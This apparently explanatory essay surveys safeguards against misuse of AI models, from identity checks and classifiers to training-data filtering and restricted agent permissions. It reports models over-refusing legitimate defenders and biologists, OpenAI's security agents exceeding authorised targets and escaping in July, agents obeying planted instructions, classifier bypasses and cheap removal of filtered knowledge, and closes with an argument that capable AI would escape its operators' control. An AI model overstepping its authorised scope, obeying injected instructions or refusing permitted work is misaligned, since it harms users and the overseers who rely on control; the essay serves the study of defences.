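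In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) describes a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but someone who wants to make a virus harder for the body to fight could also use the answer. Reading the conversation more carefully won't show which of them is asking, because the user may be lying. Wybitul therefore proposes that users prove who they are, for instance with an identity document or a certificate for handling dangerous organisms.

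Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also ask questions that a real target would find easier to answer, such as what the coworker had said and how it felt. A determined bully could still invent the answers. Any such test works only if pretending to be a defender is more trouble for an attacker than the advice is worth.

Wybitul estimates that requiring everyone who asks about pathogens to prove their identity or qualifications would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. That is a small share, but the burden would fall mostly on people who need such answers for their work or studies. Some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, and a company that links names to questions holds information that could leak.

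When an AI can't tell who is asking, it can also refuse people who mean well. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing a large share of requests from many people who defend computer systems. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6. This suits professionals, whose employers and qualifications a company can check, but a person being bullied has no certificate to distinguish them from the bully.

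### Giving partial advice

An assistant that can't identify the user can still withhold the most dangerous part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI's researchers developed to train models to do this. During training, each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the two are multiplied to give the reward. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the safety rules allow, or by suggesting a safe alternative.

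The researchers compared this method with training a model either to comply or to refuse, keeping everything else the same. On prompts about illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new method's answers as safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal method. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal method's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The new method was about as safe and clearly more useful, although OpenAI was testing its own technique.

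The mistakes also became less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, about 15 per cent of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, which had the new training, carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43 per cent for o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many ways, so some of the improvement may have causes other than the new training.

Partial advice can still be dangerous, and making it vaguer is not a reliable remedy. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks and gave them to 20 models. They sorted the replies to the ambiguous versions by the kind of help they offered, and an AI grader judged whether each was safe:

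| Kind of answer to an ambiguous request | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the risky topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers can leave out the instructions and still point to a weak spot or explain why an attack works. The models chose which kind of answer to give, so they may have answered in general terms when the request was especially risky. That could explain part of the difference, so the comparison doesn't prove that changing the task makes an answer safer. The difference is still what one would expect from the game with four situations, because a safer task lets the assistant offer something that mainly a defender can use.

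In the same experiment, safety often depended on small changes in wording. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five versions of each ambiguous request, all with the same meaning. On average, the answers were all safe for 53 per cent of the requests, all unsafe for 21 per cent and mixed for 25 per cent. A developer that tested only one wording would miss many of these failures.

Some questions have no good substitute among safer tasks. A nurse who needs to know the fatal dose of a drug gets little from general advice about storing medicines. Mattsson and colleagues add that competition discourages companies from limiting their assistants' answers, since customers want the most useful ones. They also warn that an assistant that deliberately gives worse advice could be manipulating its honest users.

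### Reaching defenders first

Even if a new model will eventually reach everyone, its developer can decide who gets it first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for computer security in *The Oracle's Gambit*. A defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. The researchers modelled this as a race in weekly rounds and assumed that a repair takes nine weeks to reach all users, based on an industry average of 63 days for fixing a flaw.

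A better AI model helped the defender much more when the attacker didn't have it too. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 2026, the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2, and attacks became about a quarter more frequent. A loss of 1 is the damage from one week's attack on an unrepaired flaw. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had the model before it, her losses fell to 9.5 and attacks became less frequent again.

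For a case with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks. This figure is shaky. Nobody had measured how often each model succeeds at each step, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the rates from test results. They also had to choose how heavily to count the downside of delaying the public release. The case for some head start is stronger, since giving one remained the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of runs when they varied the estimated rates. But the researchers assumed that the company can keep attackers from using the new AI during that time. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders preferential access to AI, warns that attackers may steal an advanced model, build their own or use a freely available one that is nearly as good.

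In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview early. Landolt and colleagues report that one of them, Mozilla, used it to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and repair them. A head start therefore has to be long enough for defenders to repair flaws as well as find them.

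Early access also has to reach organisations that can use it. In June Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Wider access protects more systems but creates more places from which the model could leak. Many defenders, including schools and hospitals that face frequent attacks, don't have the money or expertise to use such tools. *Asymmetry by Design* therefore recommends training and financial support as well as access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help for people who protect essential services.

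A head start helps defenders most when they can fix the weakness before attackers learn of it. This is often possible with software. It is much harder with a new virus for which nobody can make a vaccine, and there, giving researchers early access may help little while increasing the number of people who could misuse what they learn.

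## Safeguards that judge each request

Once the public can use a model, protection against misuse depends largely on safeguards that deal with each request as it arrives. These safeguards have to work within seconds, usually with little information about the person asking.

### From question to answer

Imagine that the nurse asks a heavily guarded assistant how much of a common medicine would kill an adult. Companies arrange their systems differently, but her question might go through six steps:

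1. The software looks up her account. If the company has verified that she works in a hospital, it may apply looser rules or give her a different model.
2. A classifier reads the question and can block it before the model starts work.
3. The model begins to answer. Depending on its training, it may answer in full, refuse, or give a safe partial answer, such as the signs of an overdose and when to call a poisons centre, but not the dose.
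4. A classifier reads the answer while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off.
5. If a classifier flags the exchange, the software shows a refusal or hands the question over to a less capable model. The handover is visible if the software tells her about it.
6. The company keeps a record of the exchange. Staff or another program may later search the records for signs of misuse and close the accounts involved.

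A filter that checks only questions has to treat a nurse and a poisoner alike when they ask the same thing about a drug. If it also checks answers, it can allow the signs of an overdose and block the amount that would cause one.

Training a model to refuse is not enough by itself. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for every situation. Developers attack their own models and train them to resist, but outsiders keep finding new attacks. Developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 show that "prompt injections", inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries.

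If a safeguard stops 93 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops ten in a row is only 0.93¹⁰, or about 48 per cent. But an attacker who succeeds on the tenth try has left nine failures in the records, so a later search may identify the attacker.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 0.5 per cent of the rest. It blocks 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in 50 of the requests it blocks are dangerous, even though it classifies 99.5 per cent of all requests correctly.

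In general, let p be the share of all requests that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of blocked requests that really are dangerous is then

s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)].

In the example, p is 0.0001, s is 0.95 and f is 0.005, so about 1.9 per cent of the blocked requests are dangerous. Raising s to 1 would barely change this share, while halving f would almost double it. The rarity of dangerous requests matters just as much. If 10,000 of the million requests were dangerous, about two thirds of the requests the same classifier blocked would be dangerous.

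A developer can reduce the number of false positives by giving flagged requests a more careful check and blocking only those that fail both. Suppose the careful check catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests that reach it and clears all but 250 of the harmless ones:

| Arrangement | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Requests given the careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 95 | 5,000 | 0 |
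| Quick check, then careful check | 90 | 250 | 5,100 |
| More sensitive quick check, then careful check | 94 | 250 | 50,100 |

Adding the careful check spares 4,750 honest users a refusal but lets five more dangerous requests through. The developer can recover most of that loss by making the quick check more sensitive. In the last row, the quick check flags 99 of the dangerous requests and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Refusing that many harmless requests would be intolerable, but here a flag only sends a request to the careful check. The example assumes the extra 45,000 harmless requests are easy to clear. An attack that fools the quick check still doesn't reach the careful one.

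False positives are also spread unevenly across subjects. If 1 per cent of the million requests are about biology, and all 5,000 false positives are among them, the quick check alone blocks half of all biology questions. A biologist might find the assistant almost useless even though most users would never notice a problem.

### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early system from Anthropic in which one classifier read the question and another read the answer. The "constitution" was a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model used these rules to generate examples for training the classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the system led to 19 more refusals, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the computing needed to run the assistant by 23.7 per cent.

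Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and compared it with three newer ones. Testers tried to get past each system and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a bypass counts as serious if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

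| System | Serious bypasses found | Attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Quick classifier, then careful classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then careful classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

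Reading the question and answer together helps because some answers look harmless on their own. It also takes more computation, so the researchers ran a less demanding classifier first. In the final version, they replaced that first classifier with a probe, which takes numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. For one freely available model, the researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

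When the probe's score is high, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This worked better than combining two classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than the two classifiers did.

The researchers ran the final version on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a trial that measured what it would have refused. For every million requests, it sent 55,000 (5.5 per cent) to the careful classifier and flagged 500 (0.05 per cent) for refusal. The 500 include any real attacks, so the number of harmless requests among them is lower.

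Comparing the final design's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025 exaggerates the improvement, because the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests. Two of the newer designs refused fewer requests than the final one did. The clearest gain is in cost, as the final version adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the assistant, assuming the rebuilt design needed as much computing as the original.

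The evidence that the final version is harder to bypass is weaker. At the rebuilt design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four serious bypasses on average. Even if the attempts were independent, there would be one or none by chance about one time in nine. No tester got the required detail on all eight questions from the final version. Nobody in the paid testing programme managed that against the version with two classifiers either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues all worked at Anthropic, and their tests covered only weapons of mass destruction. A classifier for a wider range of subjects could mistake many more harmless requests for dangerous ones.

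### Handing the question to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that, without safeguards, it could hack as well as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the general public. When a filter flagged a request, the software notified the user and passed the question to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. The company had also planned to weaken answers on one subject without telling users, but dropped the plan after protests.

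A false positive is less serious when it leads to a handover rather than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer. The user loses only the difference in quality between the two models, which may be negligible for a simple question. A company can therefore reasonably flag more requests. Even so, Anthropic's filters were remarkably broad. Understanding AI reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a handover in the first days, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally.

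Attackers found gaps in the filters too. After one bypass led the US government to impose export controls, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is reassuring about the known technique, but it is a poor guide to how the classifier will handle new ones.

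In August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) puts the reduction in biology blocks at about 85 per cent. *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* (NDTV Profit) reports that the company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with help from outside experts, then retrained it and checked that it still caught harmful content. After the change, Fable 5 could explain symptoms and laboratory results and give health workers more help with clinical tasks.

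If the filter still catches as many dangerous requests as before, most of the earlier handovers achieved nothing. Anthropic accepted them at launch because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and it had found that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious person. Starting with a wide filter for that reason is defensible, provided the company later narrows it.

Under the August rules, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5. The nurse's question is both clinical and toxicological, so it could be rerouted or not. As the substitute model improves, users lose less when their questions are rerouted, but the substitute's answers need closer checking.

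### Access for verified users

OpenAI and Anthropic have relaxed their filters much further for computer security professionals they have vetted. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders and describes it as suitable for finding flaws, reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work, including testing systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission.

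In August OpenAI tested how often its models completed the most attack-like requests, such as turning several flaws into a working attack. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*, the standard GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5 per cent of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent. Axios describes the Blue version as having no system-level security filters. If so, removing the filters made little difference, and the model's own training accounted for nearly all the refusals.

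OpenAI restricts its models' strongest security abilities to approved users, but it is widening that group. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, OpenAI let approved Daybreak participants use it for authorised security research (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*). OpenAI last changed the terms on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws. Only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first, and OpenAI planned to offer it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). It also extended early access to Astra itself, through Daybreak Blue, to more organisations and to individual researchers.

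Anthropic reorganised its own programme into three tiers in October. Defence Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialised Access is for a few organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar targets, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

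At each access tier, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defence Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports about the same success rate, 67.6 per cent, with no safeguards.

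Red Team users thus get back essentially everything the filters take away, at least on this test. The figure for Defence Access is harder to interpret, because the challenges consist of attacks that the tier is meant to block. The figure does not measure how often the tier still blocks legitimate defensive work, which matters more to most defenders.

The formula for false positives shows why a company would remove filters for people it has vetted. If only one in a million of their requests is dangerous, the classifier from the example blocks about 5,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. But safety then depends almost entirely on the vetting, because an attacker with a stolen account or the help of a dishonest employee can do whatever the tier allows. OpenAI therefore requires identity checks and legal declarations, and since September individual Daybreak users have had to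 log in with a physical security key. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved networks.

Vetting a person does not stop an agent from going beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised, then tested it on a difficult task surrounded by easy, off-limits targets. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in none. The improvement is large, but the test is OpenAI's own and draws on an incident the company already knew about.

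### Who bears the cost

Biologists currently fare worst under these safeguards. Fable 5 remains unavailable for some professional research and drug development. Anthropic has promised verified access for biologists, but the programme it opened in October was for computer security. The people most affected work on viruses, poisons and new molecules, where a better model might also do the most good.

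Security researchers have more options, but these depend on who employs them. Individual researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defence Access if they have a record of reporting flaws, which beginners lack. They can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Some researchers also say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

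O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting mainly helps companies that can afford the necessary contracts. Those companies depend on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain without a security budget. He welcomes the head start that vetting gives defenders but worries that it leaves these maintainers to deal with security flaws that other people find using automated tools.

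The objection is partly out of date. Anthropic's Defence Access is open to maintainers of open-source software, and the company aims to answer applications within days. OpenAI is paying for its own searches of open-source code, including one that prepared repairs for 948 potential flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. Both measures help the maintainers O'Shei has in mind, but not students, or hobbyists who have yet to find a first flaw.

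An organisation too small to qualify may still benefit through a supplier. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from the time of GPT-5.5, barred approved users from extending their access to their own customers. Axios reports that in August OpenAI began letting companies such as IBM and Cisco build the models into security products and services. A hospital could then use the models' abilities without being vetted itself, although it would have to buy the product.

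Verified users also give up some privacy. Anthropic requires most of them to let it keep records of their work so it can look for misuse. These records would be valuable to a thief because they may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the records in systems they control, which suits large organisations better than individuals.

Tiered access has clearly been useful to many professionals. Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count is rough because it comes from a survey of some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. It also covers only people who had access, and omits the work that excluded researchers abandoned or did more slowly, which is much harder to count.

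### Several imperfect layers

Bengio and colleagues compare a well-guarded system to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but the next slice may stop whatever passes through them. The slices are training, filters on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They judge that all current techniques have flaws, but that layering them can give much stronger protection.

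How much protection combining safeguards adds depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks, and their failures are independent, 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get through. Safeguards that use different information are less likely to fail together. For example, a classifier examines one exchange, a search of the records can reveal a pattern over weeks, and an identity check doesn't depend on the wording of a request.

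Layers can also increase false positives when each one can block a request by itself. Three such layers that each wrongly block 0.5 per cent of harmless requests could together block up to 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 in a million. A company that adds a layer may therefore need to make the existing ones more lenient, or use a handover instead of a refusal. The two-stage check protects honest users because a request has to fail both tests before the system blocks it.

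The case for layering relies more on this reasoning and on laboratory tests than on counts of prevented attacks. Bengio and colleagues note important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because developers change their models faster than anyone can study them. Despite these gaps, several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report in their 2026 survey.

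Filters, identity checks and searches of the records work only when the company runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without these safeguards. The downloaded model keeps the effects of its safety training, but people have already modified many open-weight models to disable their safeguards. In November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Judging each request may keep a new ability from most attackers for about that long, unless the developers of open-weight models find a way to leave the ability out.

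## Safeguards that limit what the system can do

A developer that leaves a dangerous ability out of a system doesn't have to work out who is asking for it, because the limit is the same for a nurse and a poisoner, whatever they say about themselves. The developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, build a system for a single field, let a system answer questions but not act, or restrict what an agent may do. Each of these makes the system less useful in a different way.

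### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training. To keep a subject out of a model, developers run a classifier over the training documents, discard those that score above a threshold, and train a new model on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous material but also more harmless material.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this at Anthropic with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On multiple-choice questions related to such weapons, the model's score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

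(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 1/3.

Scores on general knowledge, science, programming and prose didn't drop significantly. But even the unfiltered model was only slightly better than guessing on the filtered subject, so the experiment shows little about models that know the subject well. The experiment also showed that filters are hard to test. The classifier that did best on AI-written sample documents made the results slightly worse when the researchers added it to the filter for real training data.

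O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights and used a list of 6,178 biological terms. The strict filter discarded every document that contained at least two of them. A gentler filter passed those documents to a classifier, which could put them back. The researchers could also use the gentler filter only in the last stage of training, which contains more scientific text. They then asked the models questions on biology related to biological threats but harmless in itself:

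| Filter | Threat-related biology (guessing = 25%) | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then gentler in the last stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Gentler throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The strict filter removed two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing and lowered its general score by half a point. The gentler filters removed nearly as much of that advantage. Their higher general scores come mostly from a single reading test and may be due to chance. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training, but the word list was crude. It flagged more than 8 per cent of the main training documents, and in a test that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

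Discarding a whole document because one sentence is dangerous wastes the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, from the training data. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology but no worse at other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth when the researchers discarded whole documents. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the largest model tested was far smaller than a leading assistant.

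The choice of medicine also shows what honest users lose when a filter covers their field. One filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, called them "a type of bacteria". A model that doesn't know a subject may invent an answer when it should refuse, and a patient could act on it. Rathi and Radford found that further training largely solved this problem. Models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, and still answered other questions. However, the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer couldn't easily have them discuss one branch and refuse another.

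Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering by leaving viral proteins out of the training data of specialised models, which learn patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones made 99 per cent of the normal improvement on other proteins, but only 36 per cent on viral ones, though the viral figure could be anywhere from 13 to 60 per cent. The protection was also uneven, with most of the loss in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and hardly any change in predictions for the influenza family.

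Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because people can strip out other safeguards after downloading them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted more than ten times as much tampering as models with earlier safeguards. But the filter is still cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost at under $100 for the *Deep Ignorance* filter and about $80 for the one in their own largest model. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable material and the skill to use it. Getting these may be the larger obstacle, since even the harmless data and questions that researchers use as a stand-in cost more than $200,000 to make. O'Brien has since warned that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models when it isn't enough by itself.

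A filtered model can also still use dangerous knowledge in the text it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. This is a weakness if the model can search the web, but a company that runs its own model could use it to control access by keeping the removed material in a separate library open only to verified users. The nurse could then look up a fatal dose through an assistant that wasn't trained on it. Maiwald and colleagues instead describe training the model so that the dangerous knowledge sits in a small part of its weights, which the developer can remove for the public and keep for trusted users. Anthropic has studied a method called GRAM as a way to make access control more robust, but hasn't tried it at the scale of its leading models or applied it to Claude.

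Some abilities may be impossible to filter out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up offensive language almost anywhere. Anthropic says some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Finding security flaws is a likely example, because it consists largely of understanding code.

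### Systems built for one field

A narrow system learns one task or a few related tasks, and its developers must retrain it for anything else. The protein models, for example, take in a protein's sequence and return predictions about it. They can't write a fraudulent email or talk anyone into an investment because they never learned to write. By contrast, a shop's chatbot that is set up to discuss only shoes usually runs on a general model that keeps all its other abilities and is restricted only by its instructions.

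Narrow systems can be extremely useful within their field. Maiwald and colleagues credit specialised models with rapid advances in biotechnology. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a task that can take months in a laboratory. But users lose the ability to ask for whatever they need in ordinary language. A patient can't show a protein model a blood test and ask what it means, and a researcher has to know what to ask the model and how to interpret the result.

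A narrow design gives good protection against harm outside the system's field but little against misuse within it. Maiwald and colleagues warn, for example, that biological models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Developers typically release these models with open weights, and their small size makes them easy to share and modify. The developers of some biological models also filter the training data to reduce this risk.

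### Systems that answer but do not act

A developer can also keep a general model but give it no tools. The model writes text, and a person decides what to do with it. Such a system couldn't have run code on Hugging Face's machines in July, whatever it had worked out about the test. It can still explain, calculate and draft code, so it keeps most of an assistant's value as an adviser.

Under this limit, people would have to carry out every step that agents now take for them, though they would see each step before it happened. The limit does little against misuse, because an attacker can run the code that the model writes. It also depends on software around the model, so a developer can remove it by connecting tools.

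Taking away a model's tools removes its means of acting. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed going further by training a system with no goals of its own, which he calls "Scientist AI". It would explain observations and estimate how likely different claims are to be true. People could then use its predictions to judge whether another system's planned action was dangerous. Like any system that only answers questions, it would not do the work that an AI able to act could do.

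### Agents with restricted permissions

Most of the demand is now for agents, so a more common approach is to let the system act but only in certain ways. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dental appointment. It needs to read the calendar, change one entry and write to the dentist. If it has full access to the person's computer, it can also open their bank statements, and a hidden instruction in a stranger's email might tell it to forward them. An old rule in computer security, called least privilege, is to give a program only the permissions it needs. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) applies the rule to each task separately, with permissions "as transient and specific as the tasks themselves". The agent could then write only to the dentist, and would lose that permission once the appointment was moved.

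Agents also pass work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that authority should only ever shrink along the way. If the person may take the actions in set P, and the two agents in turn receive sets A and B, the second agent may take only those in

P ∩ A ∩ B,

meaning the actions that appear in all three sets. What an agent has already done can narrow this further. For example, one that has read a confidential file may lose the right to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session. Tallam has tested the program that applies these rules, but not yet with a working agent on a standard set of tasks.

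It is hard to know in advance which tools a task will need. The dentist might reply with a link to a booking form, and an agent without permission to use a browser would be stuck. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measured this problem on recorded runs of an agent in a standard test. A program drew up a plan from the user's request alone and blocked any tool that wasn't in it. This stopped about 93 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but at least 15 per cent of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. Two changes that required few extra resources recovered a good part of that loss. An existing safeguard, in which a language model selects the tools, let through 6.5 per cent of attacks with no loss of usefulness. The strictest version of the new method let through 2 per cent, but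 it probably disrupted more harmless tasks.

Newer agents may need this protection less. In a small trial with GPT-5.2 and no safeguard, the agent ignored the planted instruction in all 20 runs. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a real problem, because an agent that obeyed one planted instruction in ten would ignore it in all 20 runs about 12 per cent of the time.

A design called CaMeL separates the user's commands from everything the agent reads. As Tallam describes it, the system uses the user's request, which it can trust, to decide what steps to take and where information may go, so that untrusted text can't change either. This works well when the steps are clear from the start, but much less well for a request like "do whatever my manager asks in this email", where the steps depend on the email.

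Permissions block a forbidden action whatever the agent's reason for trying it, but they are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July showed. They also can't prevent an agent from doing harm with the access it needs. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program can put a flaw in it.

### Avoiding a dangerous combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes making these limits a policy for the whole industry. He describes advanced AI by its autonomy (how independently it acts), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He thinks the great danger is a system that matches or exceeds the best people on all three, because it could replace people altogether and would be beyond their control. He wants governments to prevent that combination and developers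 to build what he calls "Tool AI", which can be very strong in some of these respects as long as people can still control it.

A protein model lacks generality and an assistant without tools lacks autonomy, so both could qualify. Aguirre would enforce the boundary with legal limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI. These limits are easier to check because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits. But computing power is a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same chips, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits.

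Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, when autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties. Companies have since given agents a great deal of work, so restricting autonomy may now mean taking away something people already use.

### Strong enough to help, weak enough to be safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think that limited systems can't get humanity out of danger. They set out the argument in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is an AI that would only talk, and would use its skill to persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI:

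1. The problem that matters most is stopping every developer from building a superintelligence that escapes control.
2. An AI that solved this problem would have to do something that people can't. If good arguments were enough to persuade politicians, people could present those arguments now.
3. Such a feat requires general abilities. Politicians would be wary of an AI known to be able to convince anyone of anything. To succeed anyway, it would have to model people in detail, predict their reactions and steer towards a very unlikely result.
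4. Developers train these systems and don't design them part by part, so they can't confine the abilities to one purpose. An AI trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones.
5. An AI this capable could notice that escaping its operators' control would serve its goals better, whatever those goals were.

The system's weakness would no longer protect anyone, so the system would be safe only if its developers had already worked out how to give it the right goals.

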